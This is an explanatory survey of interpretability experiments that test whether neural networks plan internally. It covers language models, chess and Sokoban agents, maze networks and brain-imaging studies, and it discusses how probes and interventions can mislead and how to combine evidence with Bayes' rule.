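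Researchers can test both conditions using the choice between "a" and "an" before a noun. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that express part of a model's computation as many features, few of which are active at once. In sentences such as the one about the person who handles financial records, they found features for the upcoming noun, such as "accountant". Turning these features off made "an" less likely. In examples where a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help.

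The "accountant" features promote "an" largely through other features that select the article, rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen held the model's other features fixed, the effect of the "accountant" features on "an" became much weaker. Results were similar for "is" and "are". Small models could work out that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog", which suggests that they had computed the answer but didn't use it to choose the verb. The result was much weaker for the Spanish articles "el" and "la", because the models had few features for the upcoming noun.

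Rhyming couplets met only the first condition. After reading the first line, the larger models had features for the sound of the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced these with features for another sound, the models wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. When Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and steered the model toward the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about equally often from the original line and from the changed one.

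| Task | Can researchers read the later word or sound? | Does changing it change the ending? | Do earlier words adapt to fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article before a noun | Yes | Often | Yes, in the largest model tested |
| Rhyming couplet | Yes | Sometimes, in larger models | Little evidence |
| Animal in a story | Partly, in some models | Rarely | No sign of it |

Even the positive results are not evidence of internal search, which this definition of planning does not require.

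### What a foraging agent's activity reveals

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) combined decoding with the kind of behavioral analysis biologists use on animals. Their agent, a recurrent network with model-free training, has to survive in a world of 96 by 96 squares but sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It needs food, water and sleep, and has to avoid predators. Food patches run out temporarily, and each life begins in an unfamiliar arena. They also trained the agent to report its position relative to where it started.

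In each new arena, the agent first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where it had found food. A statistical analysis of 7,978 decisions showed that it preferred patches it had visited recently and patches where it had seen many cows, its food, and that it tended to avoid patches where it had met predators. Agents without recurrent memory did much worse. These results are good evidence that the agent remembers places and takes several facts about them into account. But it could do this with a learned rule that scores each remembered place, without predicting what would happen on the way there.

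Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained linear decoders, which are like linear probes but predict numbers, to read the agent's future position from its activations. The predictions beat their baseline up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. In a later article, also called *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) describe this result as a strong indicator of planning. They say it is hard to tell from behavior alone whether an agent plans a route to food or decides step by step. But either kind of agent can have predictable future positions, so decoding those positions doesn't clearly show which kind it is either.

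Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared the decoder's errors with a baseline, the average distance the agent moves in the same time. An observer who knew the agent's current position could probably beat that baseline too, because an agent near the edge of the arena can only move along it or inward, and this agent often returned to its starting point in the middle. A stricter baseline would predict the future position from the agent's current position, recent path, hunger and known food patches.

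Another of their results suggests that the decoder relied on the agent's record of its current position. When they removed the extra training task, decoding accuracy for both past and future positions fell to chance, yet the agent moved in much the same way. It earned less reward in large arenas but not in small ones. The agent may still have planned in a form that the decoder could not read, but then the decoding was not a reliable sign of planning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report no interventions on the activations, so their evidence supports memory and predictable movement more strongly than planning.

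### Chess without a search program

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess network distilled from Stockfish. The paper's original title, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, shows how a label can mislead. The current version makes the narrower claim that the network performs no explicit search. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero solved with tree search (95.6%).

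"No search" means only that the program around the network does not search. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a transformer, the type of network also used in language models, may learn to carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. In smaller networks of equal size, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8 and 81.3% with 16, and did not improve with 32. This pattern is compatible with a search that needs several layers, but many other computations also benefit from more layers.

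Researchers have studied a similar network more closely, the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It learned to imitate the moves that a tree search favored, and it plays well without that search. Its 15 layers and separate activations for each square of the board make it convenient to study.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a slightly different input. To target something more sophisticated than simple patterns, they chose board changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network.

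In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, reduced the log odds by 0.55. Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Removing this single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

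Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. When Jenner and colleagues blocked these heads from carrying information out of the third move's destination square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. This suggests that Leela uses these heads to compute what a piece would do after arriving there. A probe identified that square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

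Together, these results are good evidence that a future move helps determine the present one. They apply to a selected set of difficult puzzles that Leela solves, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play. A static pattern could also make the third move's square important. For example, a player may recognize a typical checkmate from the arrangement of the pieces without following the moves.

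*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined whether the chess network Leela considers alternative lines, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so Leela seems to use information about both lines when it chooses a move. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though probes decoded them with low accuracy. But Cruz could not determine whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

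Leela can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would play if each layer were the last. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, and the third move's square was again unusually important. The later layers increasingly ranked safe moves higher, while most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece. Someone who saw only Leela's moves might have concluded that it had missed the winning line.

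The training goal does not seem to explain these errors. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that Leela learns to imitate, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Leela probably learned a preference for safety that works in ordinary games but fails in these unusual positions.

### When interventions mislead

An intervention can put a network into a state that it never reaches on its own. The resulting change in behavior may then not reflect how the network normally works. Hanna and Ameisen found that strong steering toward a word could make a language model write the word where it made no sense, or repeat it and write nothing else. Setting an activation to zero causes a similar problem if that activation is never close to zero in normal use. Activations copied from another real input are individually realistic, but the network may never produce them together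 with the activations left in place. Researchers therefore compare their interventions with random ones of similar size.

Interventions can also produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela away from safe play and recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles where Leela had abandoned it. This supports their explanation, but in a broader set of puzzles, the same change also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Since the solutions are often sacrifices or attacks, any push toward aggressive moves is likely to help, whether or not Leela has already found the answer. Random steering helped much less, so the direction of steering matters, but the recovery rate probably exaggerates how many solutions Leela had already found.

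A subtler error can arise when researchers patch a combination of units instead of whole components. Suppose a network has one input and three hidden units. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, while unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so unit 1 has no effect on it. The experimenter takes the sum of units 1 and 2 from a run with an input of −1 and patches it into a run with an input of 1, leaving the difference between the two units unchanged.

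| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input of −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Input of 1, with the patch | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The patch changes the output exactly as it would if the network passed its input along through the sum of units 1 and 2. But normally only unit 3 passes the input along. The patch activates unit 2 with the information in unit 1, a pathway the network never uses.

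Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* and reported cases in language models. In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the paper's definition of the illusion is too broad because it would also include reasonable explanations. An experimenter can reduce the risk of this illusion by checking whether the patched values ever occur naturally and whether patching whole components has the same effect. Jenner and colleagues patched all of a square's activations in a layer together, which avoids this form of the problem.

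Interventions can miss planning when a network has backup pathways. If two parts of a network compute the same plan and either one is enough, removing one changes nothing, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, a later layer partly compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. In Leela, Cruz found that a second attention head carries information back from future moves in some longer lines, where the head that Jenner and colleagues had identified matters less. Removing only the head Jenner and colleagues identified could therefore miss look-ahead in those positions.

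### Can several algorithms fit the same network?

Probes and interventions can be sound and still fit more than one explanation. For example, XOR gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm could check whether at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Another could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". Both algorithms give the same answer for all four input pairs but use different intermediate steps, and a network with spare units may contain values that match the steps of both.

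*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) lists all the candidate explanations for small networks that compute functions of this kind. Several circuits (parts of the network) could reproduce the same behavior, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the same intervention tests. This goes further than the argument that finitely many behavioral tests cannot identify a planner, because the researchers could see and change everything inside the network.

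To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They run the network on two inputs, use the map to transfer one variable's value from one run to the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that any network can match any algorithm if the map is unrestricted.

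An unrestricted map can compute the algorithm itself. Activations often contain enough information to identify the input, so the map can recover the input, run the algorithm on it and write back whatever activations produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues achieved a perfect match even for language models with random weights, on a task the models could not do at all, choosing the right name to complete a sentence. A researcher using a flexible enough map could therefore "find" tree search in a network that had learned nothing, much as an oversized probe can compute a plan from the chessboard alone.

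Researchers can block the trivial matches by allowing only simple maps, and most already use linear ones. But using linear maps assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this assumption, researchers have no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict what the network will do and how to change it. For example, the account of the Sokoban network let researchers identify which weights to strengthen so that the network could solve larger levels. It is also unclear how far results from networks with a handful of units apply to large networks, which must handle many more situations but also have many more parts that could match an algorithm.

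Competing explanations may also imply the same thing about planning. Two accounts of Leela could identify different attention heads as carrying information about the third move back to the first, yet both would imply that a future move influences the present choice. The ambiguity is more serious if only one explanation includes a comparison of courses of action. In Cruz's puzzles, Leela may estimate how well each line turns out and choose the better one. Or it may recognize two tactical patterns, each of which promotes its own first move and suppresses the other's. Weakening one line would favor the other in both cases, so Cruz's patching results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

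## Which evidence together would establish internal search?

A convincing case for internal search would combine behavioral tests with internal measurements to rule out each rival explanation. The main rivals are a lookup table, a rule triggered by a cue, and stored predictions such as the successor representation. An experimenter must also allow for a planner whose model of its environment is outdated or wrong. Researchers have done most of the kinds of experiment needed, but largely on different networks, and a result about one network may not hold for another.

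### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation typically predicts for an agent that has just learned about a change in one place.

| Explanation | Changed reward | Changed transition | Extra time to compute | What probes find | Effect of editing one stored fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Passes if the table lists the case | Passes if the table lists the case | No help | Predictable moves | Changes a single choice |
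| Rule triggered by a cue | Passes while the cue is reliable | Usually fails | No help | The cue | Changes choices as the rule dictates, even if the rule is now wrong |
| Stored predictions | Passes if a stored policy suits the new reward | Fails until the agent updates them | No help without replay | Expected future visits | A reward edit shifts distant choices, but a transition edit does not |
| Planner with a good model | Passes | Passes | Helps on hard problems | Several plans, some of them rejected | Either edit shifts distant choices |
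| Planner with a stale or wrong model | Fails if the error affects the choice | Fails if the error affects the choice | Does not correct the model | Several plans and a wrong prediction | Correcting the error restores the right choice |

In a two-step task with fixed transitions, behavior cannot distinguish a planner from an agent that follows the rule "choose A if green is better". An experimenter could tell them apart by reversing the transitions in the agent's internal model without showing it any reversed transitions. A planner would then switch its choice, while an agent following the rule would not.

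Changing a reward, whether inside or outside the network, does not distinguish a planner from an agent with suitable stored predictions, because both would use the new value immediately. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to edit a transition inside the network, which changes the planner's choice but leaves the other agent's stored predictions unchanged.

In the corridor, a planner with a stale model and an agent with stale cached values both keep walking to T1 after T1's reward drops from 4 to 1. If the experimenter finds the stored reward of 4 and changes it to 1, the planner turns toward T2, but the caching agent keeps walking to T1 because it still has its old value of 3.04 at the start.

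The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that the network has trained on many layouts and learned to map each one directly to an action. Such a network could respond correctly to every change in the table, whether the experimenter makes it inside or outside the network. Researchers could distinguish it from a planner only by examining the steps between the layout and the action.

### Signs of looking ahead in the brain

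In an experiment published in 2015, neuroscientists combined a two-step task with brain imaging to find out whether people think about the second step when they make their first choice. Each trial began with a choice between two faces or between two tools. One face and one tool always led to pictures of body parts, and the other face and tool always led to scenes. The participant then made a second choice, which could earn money.

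If choosing a face leads to a reward, a planner will also favor the tool that leads to the same place. A plain model-free learner will not, because it keeps separate values for faces and tools. The 20 participants showed a mixture of the two patterns. But a person could favor the matching tool without looking ahead, by raising the values of both the face and the tool when the reward arrives.

Scenes and body parts activate different areas of the brain, so a scanner can detect which one a person has in mind. On 68 of the 272 trials, gray boxes replaced the second-stage pictures, so the activity could not come from seeing them. On these trials, people whose choices were more model-based had more activity in the area for the category they had chosen, compared with the other category (p = 0.036). People with more of this activity had weaker signals of model-free learning in the striatum (correlation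 of −0.73).

The brain activity provides evidence of looking ahead that choices alone could not, but it is weaker evidence of search. The measure was the difference between the chosen and unchosen categories, so it could not show that people had considered the option they rejected. Brain imaging is also too slow to show the order of events, and some of the activity may have come from people expecting the pictures they had just chosen. The results would also fit a learned association between each face and its destination, much like a successor representation.

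### Finding plans that the network rejects

A network that searches should represent at least one course of action that it doesn't take. This is stricter than requiring that a probe can decode the agent's future moves, which is possible for any predictable agent. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. found representations of rejected routes in the DRC agent, which plays Sokoban.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Before Haiku began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Haiku normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "habit". Haiku therefore had two candidate endings, though the experiment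 does not show that it compared what would follow from each.

Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that encoded a later word and affected the words leading up to it. A feature qualified only if suppressing it early changed the next word and at least one word after it, and removed the later word from the line. No feature qualified. The features for "habit" began to affect the output only at the last word, so Gemma seems to have selected its rhyme at that point. Both models can complete the couplet, but apparently by different methods. Gemma may still have had a plan that the researchers' features did not capture.

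Gemma met the conditions on some programming problems. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When it wrote a comma after the name of the list, features for the later "1" were already active, and suppressing them made it write a closing bracket instead of the comma. It switched between planning and improvising across similar problems, and even from one word to the next, so a conclusion about a whole model can be too broad.

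*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that when probes could read information about a plan, there was not generally a site where replacing activations changed the output. Such sites depended on the model's size and design.

### Do predicted consequences decide between the plans?

Finding two plans does not show how the network chooses between them. If it compares their predicted consequences, changing a prediction should alter the choice at a point the experimenter can calculate beforehand.

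In the corridor, the experimenter could gradually lower the reward that the network predicts at T1 while keeping its prediction at T2 fixed at 2. A planner with a discount factor of 0.97 should switch to T2 at a predicted T1 reward that depends on its position.

| Steps to T1 | Steps to T2 | Predicted reward at T1 below which a planner chooses T2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.00 |
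| 14 | 6 | 2.55 |

An agent following a rule such as "go to T2 if T1 gives less than 2" would switch at the same point everywhere. But an agent with accurate stored predictions for both routes would switch where the planner does. This test can therefore show that discounted consequences determine the choice, but not that the agent computed them by search.

The DRC agent passes only part of such a test. It abandons routes that run into obstacles, but among routes that work it tends to choose the one that connects first, even if it is longer.

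### A revaluation test inside the network

An internal revaluation test, unlike an ordinary one, keeps the input the same and edits the network's record of one reward or one transition. The experimenter then checks whether choices far from that reward or transition change the way they would if the network were searching.

The choices that should stay the same are just as important to test. For example, closing a side passage that no good route uses should have no effect. Edits should also combine correctly. If the experimenter lowers the reward at T1 to 1, a planner at the start turns toward T2. If the experimenter then lowers the reward at T2 to 0.5, the planner should turn back to T1. A disturbance that merely disrupted the agent's usual route would be unlikely to produce this reversal.

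In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made an edit of the first kind, to a network's representation of a reward. The network had been trained by reinforcement learning to find a piece of cheese in a maze. About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels marked the location of the cheese. Raising one of the 32,768 activations at that point often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

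Mini and colleagues measured this effect as the average per-step probability that the agent would follow the route to the place they had marked. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track its location. The edit had distant effects, but a network that had only learned which way to go for each cheese location would show them too.

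In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited the transitions represented inside two transformers. Each transformer read a list of the connections between neighboring squares in a maze and then wrote out a path. The researchers found features inside each transformer that stood for individual connections. When they switched one of these features on, the model could write a path through an opening that was not in its input.

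Adding connections worked better than removing them. In one model, adding a connection had the intended effect in 35% of cases, and removing one never did. But the failed removals are weak evidence about planning, because those mazes had more connections than any the model was trained on, and it could not solve them in the first place.

These edits took place just after the first of six layers, where the activations still closely reflect the input. The later layers will therefore treat the edit much like a change to the maze itself, whether they search or apply a learned mapping. A similar problem affects an experiment with the language model GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). Copying a single layer's activations from a run with a different goal or starting position never changed the model's action in 456 attempts.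 Copying every layer's activations always changed it, but that may amount to little more than giving the model the other input.

Stronger evidence requires tracing the edit's effects through the network. If the network searches internally, its representation of a plan that uses the edited transition should strengthen or weaken first, and its choice of action should change afterwards. The closest example is again the DRC agent, which produced a route straight through a wall when researchers reversed its internal signal for that obstacle.

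What the experimenter edits also matters. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the DRC agent's path channels for its own movements, they redirected its next move in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% when they used probes. They explain that the probes also relied on channels merely correlated with the plan. An edit may therefore fail because it missed the plan.

### Disabling the search

If a network passes revaluation tests by searching, disabling the search should make it fail them. The network should still do well where nothing has changed, because it can use learned habits. In the corridor, it should walk to T1 both before and after the reward drops. If it wanders or stops moving, the experimenter has probably damaged something more general.

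Erasing the DRC agent's stored plans greatly reduced the number of levels it solved. Bush and colleagues separately tested whether a DRC agent found new routes when they added or removed walls. Combining the two experiments would show whether the agent needs its stored plans to adapt to these changes.

| Step | Main example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find rejected plans | DRC agent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Found in examples |
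| Show that predicted consequences decide | DRC agent | Obstacles eliminate routes, but total cost does not decide |
| Edit a reward | Maze agent of Mini and colleagues | Partly redirects the agent |
| Edit a transition | Maze transformers, DRC agent | Changes routes, more reliably for added connections in the transformers |
| Disable the process | DRC agent | Solves far fewer levels, but researchers did not combine this with a revaluation test |

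The evidence for the DRC agent comes closest to completing the sequence. Results from the maze networks cannot fill the remaining gaps, because those networks may choose their routes in a completely different way.

### Eleven criteria for finding a plan

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) turned the main findings of Bush and colleagues into a checklist to test whether AI agents could rediscover those findings, given the trained Sokoban agent and the research question but not the results. Chung had also worked on the original research.

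| Type of evidence | What the AI agents had to find |
|---|---|
| Probing (4 criteria) | Activations predict future moves or their effects better than a baseline; the predictions cover several steps; probes can read them from the cell states; a probe needs only nearby activations |
| Plan formation (4 criteria) | Plans improve during computation; the agent revises impossible or inferior routes; routes grow from both boxes and targets; several grow in parallel |
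| Intervention (3 criteria) | Edits change the plan as intended; the edits use directions that a probe learned; they make the agent take the longer of two routes |

The AI agents worked in Station, a simulated research community where they could run experiments, exchange messages and publish papers for one another. Each run began with six agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had no internet access. Over three runs, Station met an average of 8.33 of the 11 criteria, or 75.8%. Of two other research systems, Codex Multiagent-v2 met 6.1%, and AI Scientist-v2 met between 6.1% and 19.2%, depending on the model it used.

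Station's agents were better at probing than at explaining how plans form or intervening on them. They failed to discover that routes grow from both ends. Station's score fell to 57.9% when Du and Chung removed both the supervisor that kept agents on their chosen projects and the periodic sessions in which agents reviewed their own work. It fell especially far on interventions, which require an agent to build on its earlier probing results.

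GPT-5.5 did the grading, and its verdicts matched those of an author of the original research in 64 of 66 cases. The models' training data may have included the original paper, which appeared in 2025. But the other research systems used the same models and scored far lower, so recall alone is unlikely to explain Station's result.

The checklist describes well what researchers found in one network, but it isn't a general test for search. An agent that searched only forward from the boxes would fail one criterion, and one that spread its plan across the whole network might fail another. A network could also meet all 11 criteria without anyone running an experiment that edits a reward or transition or disables the search.

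### Checking the methods on known systems

Researchers could check how reliable these tests are by first applying them to systems whose workings they already know. The tests should correctly distinguish systems built to search from those built without search.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, describes several suitable positive controls. A value iteration network learns a small model of its surroundings and repeatedly updates the value of each place in that model, within its own layers. TreeQN runs a tree search over a learned model inside a tree-shaped network. TreeQN is the better control for rejected plans, because value iteration compares actions at every place without listing complete routes. Before using either network as a control, researchers should confirm that the trained network uses its planning component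 as the designers intended.

MuZero's search runs in a program around its networks, so a researcher would have to record the activations from the whole search and analyze them together. The advantage of studying MuZero is that its search can be switched off. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) compares versions of MuZero that use search only for learning, only for acting, or for both. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) explains that MuZero trains its policy network to match the results of its search. A version that searches only for learning therefore acts from a distilled policy, so it is a natural comparison for one that also searches when it acts.

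MuZero can also serve as a test case for a planner with a wrong model, because researchers can run its search with either the learned model or the true rules, as He and colleagues did. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports that the search can correct some of the learned model's errors. A good test for search should give a positive result in both cases.

The safest negative control is a successor-feature policy small enough to store in a table, because a researcher can check every step of its calculation. Larger networks, including distilled policies, are less reliable controls because they may have learned to look ahead.

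*INTACT* (2026) describes a different kind of negative control, a system that learns a predictive world model but can choose actions directly, without search. A test that detected search in this direct mode would give a false positive, because the system has a model but is not using it to search. *LePlanner* (2026) describes a borderline case. Its controller uses a learned model to refine its actions, as a planner might, but it makes a fixed number of refinements that it learned in training. Extra refinements might improve its choices even if it never compared separate plans.

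These papers provide systems for calibrating the tests, but researchers would still need to measure how often each test gives the wrong answer on those systems. Suppose an internal edit has the predicted distant effect in 14 of 20 networks that search and in 1 of 20 that don't. The effect is 14 times as likely in a network that searches. This estimate is very uncertain, because 1 case in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 25%, which would reduce the ratio to less than 3.

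### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much such results should change someone's mind. The odds of a hypothesis after a result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a network searches internally. The network passes a revaluation test that 75% of searching networks and 50% of others would pass, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. It then shows the predicted distant effect of an internal edit, which 70% of searching networks and 5% of others would show, a ratio of 14.

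| Evidence | Calculation | Odds of search | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1/4 | 0.25 to 1 | 20% |
| Passes the revaluation test | 0.25 × 1.5 | 0.375 to 1 | 27% |
| Also shows the distant effect | 0.375 × 14 | 5.25 to 1 | 84% |

Almost all of the increase comes from the internal edit. If the network had failed the revaluation test, the ratio would have been 25% to 50%, or one half. The probability would have fallen only to 11%, because planners often fail such tests too.

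Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the test results are independent given whether the network searches, and they may not be. If every network that shows the distant effect would also pass the revaluation test, passing it adds no evidence once the effect is known. The odds that the network searches are then 14 to 4, a probability of 78%.

A shared mistake about the method can do more damage. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the edit does not change just one stored fact, but also pushes the network directly toward the expected action. In that case, 70% of networks would show the effect whether they search or not. The chance of seeing it in a network that doesn't search is then

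0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.18

The ratio falls from 14 to 0.70/0.18, or 3.9. Together with the revaluation test, this gives odds of 1.46 to 1, or 59%.

Repeating the edit in other places would not solve the problem. If a second edit also worked but the same flaw could explain both results, the probability would be only 65%, and no number of further edits of the same kind would raise it noticeably. A researcher who treated the two edits as independent would wrongly calculate 99%. Testing the edit on known systems could help much more. If that reduced the chance of a flaw from 20% to 2%, a single successful edit and the revaluation test would together give a probability of 81%.
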